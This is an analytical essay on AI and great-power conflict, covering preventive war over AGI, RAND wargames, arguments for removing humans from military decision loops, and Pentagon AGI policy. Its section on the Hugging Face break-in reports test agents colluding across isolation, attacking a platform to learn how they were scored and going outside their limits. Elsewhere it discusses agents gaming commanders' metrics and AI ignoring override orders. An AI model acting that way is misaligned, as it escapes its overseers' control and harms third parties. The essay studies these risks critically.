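Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine the most extreme version of this fear, which they call "trampling": the United States gains a decisive advantage through AI and uses it to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that such an advantage is likely to be possible, but an adversary that wrongly expected the United States to gain one might still attack.

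The fact that private companies are building the AI may not reassure foreign governments. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's ability as an extension of American state power. The Trump administration's language does not help to reassure them either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the president's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

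A government that feared for its survival might hope to keep an attack limited. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, describes how an adversary might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against American data centres and chip factories. If it thought a limited attack could remove the American lead, it might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. One argument for racing is that superintelligence would be decisive, but the more convincing that argument is, the more reason a rival has to attack before the race ends.

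Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to trample anyone. Their model has an American government that is either restrained or aggressive, and an adversary that can't tell which. The adversary can either fight now and lose an amount *c*, or wait. If it waits and the government turns out to be aggressive, it loses a larger amount, *V*. It does better to fight if *V* multiplied by its estimate of the chance of being trampled is greater than *c*.

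A public promise helps only if an aggressive government would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from domination. Suppose domination is worth 500 to such a government and it would lose 50 by breaking its word. It would make the promise, wait for its advantage, break the promise and come out 450 ahead. The adversary can work this out, so it learns nothing from the promise. Spending money up front to show good faith fails for a similar reason. An aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding an early war than a peaceful one does, so it would be willing to spend the money too.

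In what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, penalties that look large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. There is also a "type shift" problem, in which a government may be restrained now and aggressive later, either because voters replace it or because great power changes what its leaders want. A foreign government that trusts one American president must still consider whether it can trust the next.

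### Ways to make restraint believable

Washington could begin only modest remedies soon, such as appointing people with a record of restraint and keeping up regular diplomacy. Developers could require respect for other countries' sovereignty in their model specifications, which set out how a model should behave, and the government could audit any attempt to remove that requirement.

Congress could also get a larger role. Some secret Pentagon weapons programmes have a "waived" status that limits reporting to a handful of senior legislators. Patell and Guest suggest barring this status for weapons derived from AI. They would also consider requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike and closing loopholes in the rules for reporting covert action. The wording would need care, because an earlier bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last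 more than a week, and a strike by AI might involve no service members and end within a week.

Some of these steps could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly wrote new rules for AI-derived superweapons, a foreign intelligence service might reasonably conclude that the Pentagon expected to acquire such weapons.

More ambitious remedies try to make trampling costly or impossible:

| Remedy | How it would work | Main difficulty |
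|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The United States keeps many AI chips in a country it doesn't control and uses them remotely. That country seizes or destroys them if Washington breaks its promise. | An AI-enabled military might take the chips back, or no longer need them |
| Active shields | Weapons fire only after detecting an enemy attack. | Either side might fool the sensors, and the United States might build ordinary weapons as well |
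| Automatic degradation | A first strike by the United States triggers the loss of important American assets, such as power to military data centres. | An enemy might fake the trigger |
| Models that refuse to help | American AI reliably refuses to design weapons for domination. | Nobody can yet make refusals fully reliable or prove that no secret model exists |

Patell and Guest acknowledge that these ideas are far outside normal policy. The chips in escrow are perhaps the most practical, because their owner could keep using them, but it is hard to imagine Congress letting a foreign government destroy a large part of America's computing power. A model that refuses to design weapons could still help with ordinary science that leads to weapons, or help build a successor that refuses nothing.

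Modest measures could prevent an attack without proving that the United States has good intentions. An adversary has reason to attack first only if it thinks it likely enough that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, and that it will use the advantage to dominate others. Suppose the adversary rates the harm from being dominated at 100 and the harm from fighting now at 20. If it sees a 50 percent chance that the United States will gain such an advantage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then use it, its expected harm from waiting is 30, so it attacks. If diplomacy and new laws reduce the 60 percent to 30 percent, the expected harm falls to 15 and it waits.

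The United States might not have to restrain itself forever. If the adversary expects to catch up within five years, it only needs to trust the United States for that long. But that period would include at least one presidential election, so the type-shift problem would remain.

### RAND's exercises with an imagined AGI

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate how the US government might respond when a rival gets AGI. Participants play the National Security Council's principals committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the group has to recommend a response. The scenarios include Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency.

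*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. Intelligence agencies first tell the players that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says its own system has passed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for direct government support.

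The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would bring a durable first-mover advantage, because much of their advice depended on the answer. Those who expected such an advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views on the advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China.

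The players also disagreed about safety. Some worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity, and recommended slowing Chinese progress or speeding up America's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players often suggested more investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, and some proposed giving the companies sensitive or even classified data.

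These results fit the worked case well, since players who believed in a large and lasting shift were more willing to risk a crisis. But the exercise can't show that the belief caused the choice. Players who already favoured confronting China may have found claims of a decisive advantage more persuasive. Six runs are also too few to estimate how often a real committee would choose confrontation, and the players didn't face the consequences of a real war.

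The exercise also leaves out the Chinese government's decisions, because the participants all play American officials. Chinese leaders might see an American plan to slow a Chinese project as the start of a war, even if American officials considered it moderate. A game with a separate Chinese team could test for such misunderstandings, though its results would still depend on how well the players understood Chinese leaders.

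Rich Girven, writing about the RAND series, describes AGI policy as "still largely speculative" and sees the exercises as practice, which is probably their best use. They can reveal that nobody in the government is able to judge a company's claim to have AGI, or that two departments have incompatible plans. METR's long review of Anthropic showed how hard such claims are to judge. A committee that discovers this problem in an exercise has time to hire people who can work on it.

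### Reasons to hold back, and when they might fail

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks as harmless as training a computer model.

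Disbelief is the least dependable of these restraints because it can disappear quickly. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier within three months, and a head of government could change their mind after one intelligence briefing. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war would become especially likely if a rival's leading AIs were evidently improving themselves rapidly. Disbelief also has a drawback, since leaders who think superintelligence is fiction won't prepare for the chance of losing control of it.

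Doubts about whether a strike would work should last longer. In the worked case, a rival that was 90 percent sure of the shift would expect to lose 27. A limited strike with only a 60 percent chance of preventing the shift would save the rival about 16 on average. If striking meant losing 20, the rival would do better not to strike, even though it was nearly certain of the danger. Like Frelinger and Mueller, Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing and protecting data centres, which would further reduce the benefit of a strike. They add that if AGI depends on enormous data centres, a few vulnerable sites would be particularly tempting targets.

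The risk of nuclear retaliation is the strongest restraint on attacking first. Suppose the strike carries a 2 percent chance of nuclear war, which the rival counts as a loss of 1,000. This adds 20 to the expected loss from striking and brings it to 40, more than the rival would lose even if AGI were certain to shift the balance. A government that expected only to become weaker would have to be reckless to attack.

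If the government expects to be destroyed, so that its loss is 100 instead of 30, the same strike would save it 54 on average, and it would attack despite the nuclear risk. Burdette and Demelash also think that leaders might gamble on war if they expected to be at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and thought they could use force without a general war. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, although the Soviet Union could already hit American cities with missiles based elsewhere.

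A state that trusts its second-strike capability has little reason to expect destruction. The government most likely to attack first would be one that had lost confidence in its nuclear forces, or expected to lose it soon, but still thought it could damage the rival's project. Quieter submarines and better-hidden launchers would therefore reduce a state's incentive to attack a rival's data centres.

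All these restraints could fail if governments misjudge their relative strength. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each expect to win. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its networks. Governments usually find it easier to bargain when they know more about each other's military strength, but a government can't reveal a hidden cyber weapon without giving the target a chance to block it.

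Taiwan is probably the most likely place for these fears to contribute to a war, because a large share of the world's advanced chips are made there and Beijing already claims the island. China could try to cut off America's supply with a blockade, without firing at American territory. Beijing might expect this to do China much less harm than a strike on a data centre in Texas, and it could present the blockade as part of the long-running dispute over sovereignty. The United States would then have to decide whether China wanted the island, the chips or both, and whether to fight before its own supply ran short.

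## Whether armed forces could keep control of highly capable AI

A government that races to build AGI, or considers attacking a rival's project, usually assumes that the AGI will do what its owner wants. If it might not, it is less useful as a weapon. The British army had a similar problem with chlorine at Loos in 1915, when the wind blew some of the gas back over its own troops. A badly controlled AI could fail in more ways. It could attack the wrong country, continue fighting after a ceasefire, or start a war that its government was trying to avoid. Alignment, the degree to which an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, therefore affects military strength as well as safety.

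Poor control also weakens deterrence, because a threat works only if the rival can avoid punishment by complying. If Beijing thought American AI agents might attack Chinese networks whatever China did, it would have less reason to back down in a crisis.

A rival may also mistake a malfunction for an ordered attack. After an American malfunction, the warning line that Washington and Beijing discussed in autumn 2026 would help only if Beijing believed the caller. Beijing might not, because Washington would probably also deny an attack it had ordered.

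### The case for taking people out of the loop

Armed forces distinguish between a person "in the loop", who approves each attack, and a person "on the loop", who watches the system and can stop it. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, argues in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that in wars after 2030, any military that insists on either arrangement will lose. He expects AGI to push combat past a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves faster than people can think.

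In Lacey's scenario, AI agents defend their own side's networks and attack the enemy's within seconds of the start of a war. Millions of cheap drones then search for the enemy's defences. Some are sent to be shot down so that they can report what hit them. Millions more follow to attack what the first wave found. Agents travel with the swarms in case communications fail. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 at the first target, a local agent reassigns the rest, and a more senior agent can bring in drones from another region or abandon the Taiwan Strait. If a commander paused the operation to think, the enemy's machines would have time to win.

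Lacey would leave the decision to start a war to people, because false alarms have come close to causing nuclear war. He also accepts that AGI might break down when it encounters something unlike its training data, and that soldiers would still have to hold ground afterwards. People would contribute to the opening battles mainly beforehand, by writing the "commander's intent", which is normally a short statement of what an operation should achieve. Lacey expects it to grow to tens of thousands of pages and to be the last order anyone gives the system. Officers would have to include any moral limits in it, because the AI would otherwise pursue its aims without such limits.

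### How much of war is too fast for people

Lacey reports that Palantir's Maven made American targeting five times faster and that adding Anthropic's Claude brought another tenfold increase, which let American forces carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. That is about one strike every four minutes. If a team needed half an hour to review each strike, seven or eight teams working around the clock could keep up. The war in Iran therefore doesn't show that people have to stop reviewing individual strikes, although nobody could review every strike in Lacey's scenario, where a million a day would require about 21,000 teams.

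Much of the gain in Iran came from faster staff work. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven can process damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes, and American officials consider this speed a distinct combat advantage. A force can gain that advantage while still having officers choose targets from the list.

Lacey's argument about delay is stronger than his argument about volume, because hiring more people doesn't help any one of them think faster. A warship may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, and the US Navy has had guns that can do this automatically since 1980. Cyber defence may need to be as fast. But few decisions to bomb a new city or cross another country's border have to be made within a minute. Lacey's argument is therefore strong for defence against missiles and malware, but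 much weaker for decisions that widen a war. These are hard to separate in his scenario, because the drones that find the enemy's defences are followed at once by drones that attack far behind those defences.

Even defensive automated weapons have killed friendly forces. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after classifying them as missiles, and three airmen died. The crews could have intervened, but they had been trained to trust the software.

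### Winning wars and starting them

Lacey makes an exception to human control over the start of a war. He wants military systems ready to defend themselves without permission if the enemy attacks, since the first battles might be over before a president could decide. Software would then have to judge whether an attack had begun, and in a crisis that judgment comes close to deciding whether to go to war.

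Suppose two countries both have such systems, and each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of mistaking something harmless for an attack. Over a 30-day crisis, there is about a 6 percent chance that at least one of them opens fire by mistake, and the other country's system would then detect a real attack.

Automated share trading has shown how quickly such reactions can build on each other. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs responded to one another's sales, then mostly recovered. The fall stopped partly because an exchange paused all trading in one futures market for five seconds, but nobody can impose such a pause on two armies.

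A force should therefore count the wars that automation might start as well as those it might win. In the strongest version of Lacey's claim, a force that keeps people in the loop always loses, while an automated force wins half its wars. Suppose that losing a war does a country 100 units of harm and winning one does 20. If a crisis has a 5 percent chance of becoming a war, the expected harm is 5 units with people in the loop and 3 without them. But if automation raises the chance of war above about 8 percent, the automated force is the worse choice, even though it is far better at fighting. A supporter of Lacey could reply that a force certain to lose invites attack, so keeping people in the loop would also make war more likely. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured either.

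Some senior American officers are cautious too, as AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, thinks AI could decide which targets to hit. But he said people must be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026). His condition is reliability, so better AI could meet it. His civilian superiors put more weight on speed, and the Pentagon has said moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

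### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been in contact. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

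Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, compares this and similar incidents at Anthropic to a guided missile that veers off course after people have launched it. Biddle objects to the conclusion, popular in the industry, that computers now have bad intentions. An armed force doesn't need to settle that question, because an attack on the wrong target is a serious failure whatever caused it. But the missile comparison understates the problem, because a faulty missile can land almost anywhere, whereas these agents went after a target that was useful to them, and hundreds of them did so together.

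OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, so the incident is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. It is more relevant to armed forces, because a cyber command would also give its agents offensive tools and a broad goal, and would rely on them to stay within limits.

The agents' apparent motive is a problem for Lacey's plan, which depends on AI that pursues what the commander wants. An agent that seeks a high score may instead pursue whatever the commander measures. If headquarters judged its agents by the number of launchers destroyed, they might waste missiles on easy decoys that counted as launchers. A longer statement of the commander's intent would help only if the agents were trying to follow that intent. Lacey also expects wartime AI to keep reprogramming itself, so that by the end of the first day it may be ten times better at fighting. Prewar tests would then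 be a poor guide to the system fighting the war.

Using many AI systems does not protect against loss of control. If each of 700 officers had a small chance of disobeying an order, most would still follow it, but copies of one model share the same flaws, so a situation that makes one fail may make many fail at once. An army could reduce this danger by using several different models, but they would be harder to coordinate.

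### What officials expect, and the Robot Insurgency exercise

In a survey published in September 2026, dozens of current and former officials put the probability that humans will lose control of AI at 10 percent or more (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*). Nearly half of the respondents were serving or had served in the Defense Department.

"Dozens" doesn't show how common this view is among the many thousands of people who work on American national security. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. Losing control can also mean very different things. One official might imagine rogue agents disrupting hospitals for a week, while another might imagine people never regaining control. In the same month Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than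 10 percent, which is far more alarming than the same chance of a week of disruption.

The survey still matters, because defence officials plan for many dangers they consider much less likely than 10 percent. But an official who sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of American AI may still conclude that America should hurry, if they see a 20 percent chance of losing control of Chinese AI.

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, part of the "Day After AGI" series, lets officials practise for AI that attacks without orders. The mock White House committee first has to work out whether a rival is behind the attack, whereas in Two Moonshots it has to judge how strong a rival might become. If the President's advisers blame China for an attack that no government ordered, they may start a war, but if they mistake a Chinese attack for a malfunction, they leave China free to try again.

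The exercise can't show how likely an insurgency is, because its designers wrote one into the scenario. Because the game included only American officials, it also can't test whether a foreign government would believe Washington's explanation, which might matter more in a real crisis than anything the committee decided.

### The Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an incorrect intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the episode for CNN in September, citing four people familiar with it. AI played a fairly mundane part, and no agent escaped human control.

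*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the CNN report. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military.

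Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's story, in which two of the four sources said armed Americans were preparing to board. One of them and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding.

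The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story, adds that US Central Command did not immediately respond either, and that CNN did not specify the real cargo or the ship's destination. AFP and Biddle both relied on CNN, so their accounts don't independently confirm the story. The public evidence consists of four anonymous sources, though they agree on the main points.

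It is harder to judge how close the two countries came to war. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". Biddle writes that the episode could have led to human extinction. In a partial precedent from 1993, which did not involve AI, the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese ship on its way to Iran, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons. The ship spent weeks at sea under American surveillance before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found nothing. The Chinese government was furious, but there was no war. An armed boarding during a war in the region would have been more dangerous, since one frightened sailor could have started a fight. Still, several more things would have had to go wrong before the two countries used nuclear weapons.

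Biddle complains that the technology world worries about rogue AI while ignoring an error people made with AI they were supervising. But IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. The senators also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. Their letter relies on press reports for both incidents and doesn't independently establish either. An inspector general with access to the chatbot's records could determine what it was asked and what it answered.

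### Whether a person in the loop would catch the mistake

The officials who stopped the operation caught the false report about the ship by checking the underlying intelligence. Those who let it through had read only the report, which had a familiar format and gave them no obvious reason to doubt it. CNN found that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for checking AI output. Two fairly easy precautions would be to label any report that AI helped to write and to have a second analyst check the original evidence before anyone acts on the report.

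Psychological research suggests that people won't make such checks unprompted. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes a Wharton business school study in which people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the answers. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". In a Princeton study, a popular chatbot's default way of talking made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Intelligence officers may do better, because they have more training than most users and more to lose from a mistake, but they also work under greater time pressure.

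The operation against the ship was probably saved because sending aircraft and a boarding party takes hours, long enough for somebody to ask where a claim came from. Lacey cites reports that Israel's Lavender system, early in the war in Gaza, left commanders only 20 seconds to decide on a target. That is too short to check a target's history, so a person who is formally in the loop adds little to the system's judgement.

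This makes a rule that only requires human involvement less useful than it sounds. An officer who approves a target every 20 seconds would satisfy at least the broad version of the understanding on human involvement that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in November 2026. An effective rule would have to set how much time the officer gets and what evidence they see. Neither government could easily verify the other's compliance, and each would suspect the other of skipping the check to save time.

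Commanders could instead fix limits in advance. A swarm might be free to attack radars inside a marked area for two hours, with no weapons able to reach beyond it and no authority to extend its own mission. People would make the slower decisions about where, when and how much to attack, and the machines would make the fast ones within those limits. Lacey would probably object that an enemy without such limits could exploit them, for example by moving its radars out of the area. A commander might accept that disadvantage to avoid a swarm that could escalate the war on its own. The limits would also have to hold against both the enemy and the AI itself, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face went outside theirs.

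### What a country keeps after accidents and disruption

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact unpredictably and leave little room to correct errors. Jackson expects AI agents to make such "normal accidents" more common, because organisations are adding fast and unpredictable software to systems that were already complicated.

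In an army that uses several AI agents, one agent's mistake could affect the decisions of the others. A supply agent might misread a stock figure and send a brigade's shells to the wrong depot. A planning agent might then see the shortage and postpone an attack, and a third agent might move the aircraft assigned to protect it. Each agent would be acting sensibly on the information it had.

Jackson treats competition over AI as five races: to build AGI, to use AI throughout the economy, to dominate the world market for it, to turn it into military and intelligence power, and to avoid a disaster caused by cutting corners on safety. Reaching AGI first would bring benefits over many years instead of a single prize, and accidents would reduce those benefits. A slower country could therefore overtake the leader.

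Suppose one country's AI brings it benefits of 100 a year, but it loses 40 of that to accidents. A second, more careful country starts two years later with the same benefits and loses only 10 a year. Six years after the first country started, each has gained a total of 360, and the second is ahead from then on. If the first country loses only 20 a year, the second doesn't catch up until 18 years after the first started. Jackson's argument is therefore much stronger if accidents do a lot of damage. His evidence that they might is mostly a list of early civilian incidents, such as agents that leaked sensitive data or wiped a company's code, along with a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Only one in five of those companies said it had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents.

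The calculation also assumes that the second country has the full 18 years, or the full six. If the leader could turn two years of AI progress into a military victory, its later accidents would do little to help the country it had defeated. A country that manages its own AI carefully could still be harmed, because Jackson expects some failures to spread between countries through shared networks and supply chains. But an armed force that expects a long rivalry has good reason to spend money on testing, backups and people who can spot a bad report, even if this slows adoption a little.

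The Pentagon office set up to oversee the responsible use of AI has struggled to find those people. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Individual commands do some of their own checking, so the vacancies don't prove that AI use goes unchecked. But the false report about the Chinese ship came from one of those commands, and nobody there caught the error before the report reached the forces that were to act on it.

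## How the United States weighs AGI against AI it can use now

Congress has told the Pentagon by law to prepare for AGI. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets American defence policy, orders the department to form an AGI committee and report by the end of January 2027. Three weeks after the act became law in December 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy to put existing AI into service as fast as possible. That effort has since received more money and much tighter deadlines than the preparations for AGI.

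### What section 1535 requires

The AI Futures Steering Committee has very senior members. Its chairs are the deputy secretary of defence, who runs the department from day to day, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking officer. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, names eleven other posts. They include the second-in-command of each armed service, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The committee must:

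- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI, and for reducing its risks
- forecast how current models, agents, new kinds of chip and other technologies could lead to AGI
- assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any attempt to build AGI
- work out what advanced AI would do to the department's networks, doctrine, training and commanders
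- draft a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with measurable goals and estimates of the money, people and infrastructure it would take
- analyse the threat from adversaries' advanced AI, including AGI, and develop ways to counter it

The adoption strategy must set out ethical, policy and technical guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" in place "to the extent practical", and it must assess people's ability to override AI through policy or technical controls. A rule that lets a colonel order a system to stop is a policy control, and it fails if the system ignores the order. A technical control, such as a switch that cuts the system off from its network, would still work. The law requires the committee to study overrides but doesn't require any AI system to have one. The words "to the extent practical" would also let a committee persuaded by James Lacey conclude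 that human decisions are too slow for much of modern combat.

The policy on future AI is unusual because military rules usually cover equipment that already exists. What counts as future AI also changes quickly. When the act passed, the OpenAI models that broke into the British test network a year later would have counted as more advanced than any existing system. A policy that takes a year to write could therefore apply to products already on sale.

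The law doesn't define AGI. When negotiators published the provision, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, which requires a system to match or exceed people "across any task". An AI that planned campaigns brilliantly but couldn't run a field kitchen would not meet that definition, so the committee could put off the subject for years. The September 2026 executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" didn't settle the question either, because it didn't change the wording of existing statutes.

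The defence secretary had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and it must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must send Congress the committee's findings by 31 January 2027 and publish everything except a classified annex. The committee then has eleven months left before the section expires on 31 December 2027.

### How Congress changed Senator Rounds's bill

The idea came from Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, who introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), in July. The members and deadlines in the bill are the same as in the final law, but much of the rest is different.

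| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Subject | AGI, defined as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks" | AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI, with no definition of AGI |
| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Ethical, policy and technical guardrails, and an assessment of people's ability to override AI |
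| Money | Resources needed, including purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Broad needs for funding, staff and infrastructure |
| Partnerships with companies | Ways to adopt AGI through them | No equivalent task |
| Meetings | No schedule | At least every three months |

Rounds's version was closer to a plan for buying AGI. It referred to financing methods such as purchase commitments, which are promises to buy a product before it exists and help the supplier raise money to make it. The US government made such commitments for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Congress dropped the references to these methods and added the work on human override, so the final version puts more weight on control and less on acquisition.

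The broader subject gives the committee work to do even if its members think AGI is science fiction, since they can hardly deny that next year's models will be better than this year's. But it also means the committee could satisfy much of the law with a report on the next generation of chatbots and a few cautious paragraphs about AGI.

### A senior committee without staff

Section 1535 gives the committee no money or staff of its own. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expect the committee's busy members to be tempted to hand the work to subordinates with less authority, who might write a report that meets the legal requirements but puts off the difficult disagreements. The committee might also meet only three or four times before the report is due. At two hours a meeting, members would have at most eight hours together to agree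 on how the armed forces should handle AGI.

As of 30 June 2026, no public material showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or whether it had met. The law doesn't require the department to announce either, so the absence of such material is only weak evidence of neglect. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the plans within 60 days and suggested that the committee look at competition with China. Basumallik and colleagues see this as a good sign, because one or two persistent legislators can keep a small project going in a very large department. They also note that the Pentagon has used such committees before to speed up work on software and autonomous systems.

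The steering committee has a very broad subject and must borrow its staff, whereas two earlier projects started with money or a team assigned to a specific problem. The Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons, began as a congressional initiative in 1991, and Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of existing defence funds on it. Project Maven, the source of today's Maven system, started in April 2017 as a small Pentagon team using AI to find objects in drone video, and American forces were using its software in the Middle East by the end of that year.

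### The January 2026 strategy and its bet on speed

Hegseth's AI strategy, a memo of 9 January 2026, sets up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader.

| Project | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to plan campaigns and manage battles |
| Ender's Foundry | AI-driven simulations prepare forces for enemies who use AI |
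| Open Arsenal | Intelligence about enemy technology leads to new weapons sooner |
| Project Grant | AI helps commanders adjust deterrence as an adversary reacts |
| GenAI.mil | Staff throughout the department use commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take over office work |

None of these projects needs AGI, although a more capable model would improve nearly all of them. The strategy is therefore close to the view that adoption matters more than invention. It also requires the department to put commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. If a company released something close to AGI, parts of the armed forces could have it within a month, perhaps before the steering committee's next quarterly meeting.

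The memo's most contested claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Whether this is true depends on the system. Suppose each month of delay sets the armed forces back 10 units of advantage, and proper testing takes three months, for a total loss of 30. For a program that drafts supply requests, testing might remove a 20 percent chance of a mistake that would set them back 50. This would prevent an average loss of 10, less than the 30 lost to delay, so the army should use the program at once. For a drone swarm that picks its own targets, testing might remove a 5 percent chance of an attack on a neutral country that would set them back 2,000. This would prevent an average loss of 100, so the army should wait.

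In a war, each month of delay might do 40 units of harm instead of 10. Three months of testing would then do 120 units of harm, so deploying the swarm early would make sense despite the danger. Hegseth's claim is therefore most defensible for office tools and for forces already under attack. As a general rule in peacetime, it encourages officials to skip tests on the systems that need them most.

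Congress took a more balanced approach in the same act that created the committee. Section 1513 requires a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys, covering dangers such as insider threats, poisoned training data and tampering. The department must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing national security risks. Basumallik and colleagues suspect that the memo shows which side officials will favor, and they advise Congress to check that officials actually consider both.

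### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to speed up its use of advanced AI. Each was worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees' Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*. The January strategy then required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had mostly used for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

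Each side had a reasonable point. A commander can't plan around a tool whose maker might forbid a legal operation, and voters elect presidents, not technology companies, to decide how the country fights. Anthropic raised reliability as well as ethics, arguing that current models weren't dependable enough to choose human targets on their own. A company that builds a model has better evidence about its failures than most of its customers. The law also barely addresses some uses that became practical only with recent AI.

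The quarrel was about existing models, but a similar one over AGI would be more serious. If only one company had an AGI and refused to let the armed forces use it, the government could give way, seize the technology or do without. It had an easier choice in February 2026, because OpenAI quickly agreed to supply its own models. Even so, the Pentagon found it hard to manage without Claude. The United States went to war with Iran the day after the ban, and American forces reportedly kept using Claude to help select targets.

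### NSPM-11 and buying from several companies

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so they could quickly adopt "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". It also calls for AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". In one sense, this means AI that obeys its commanders. Given the recent dispute with Anthropic, it probably also means that suppliers shouldn't be able to overrule those commanders.

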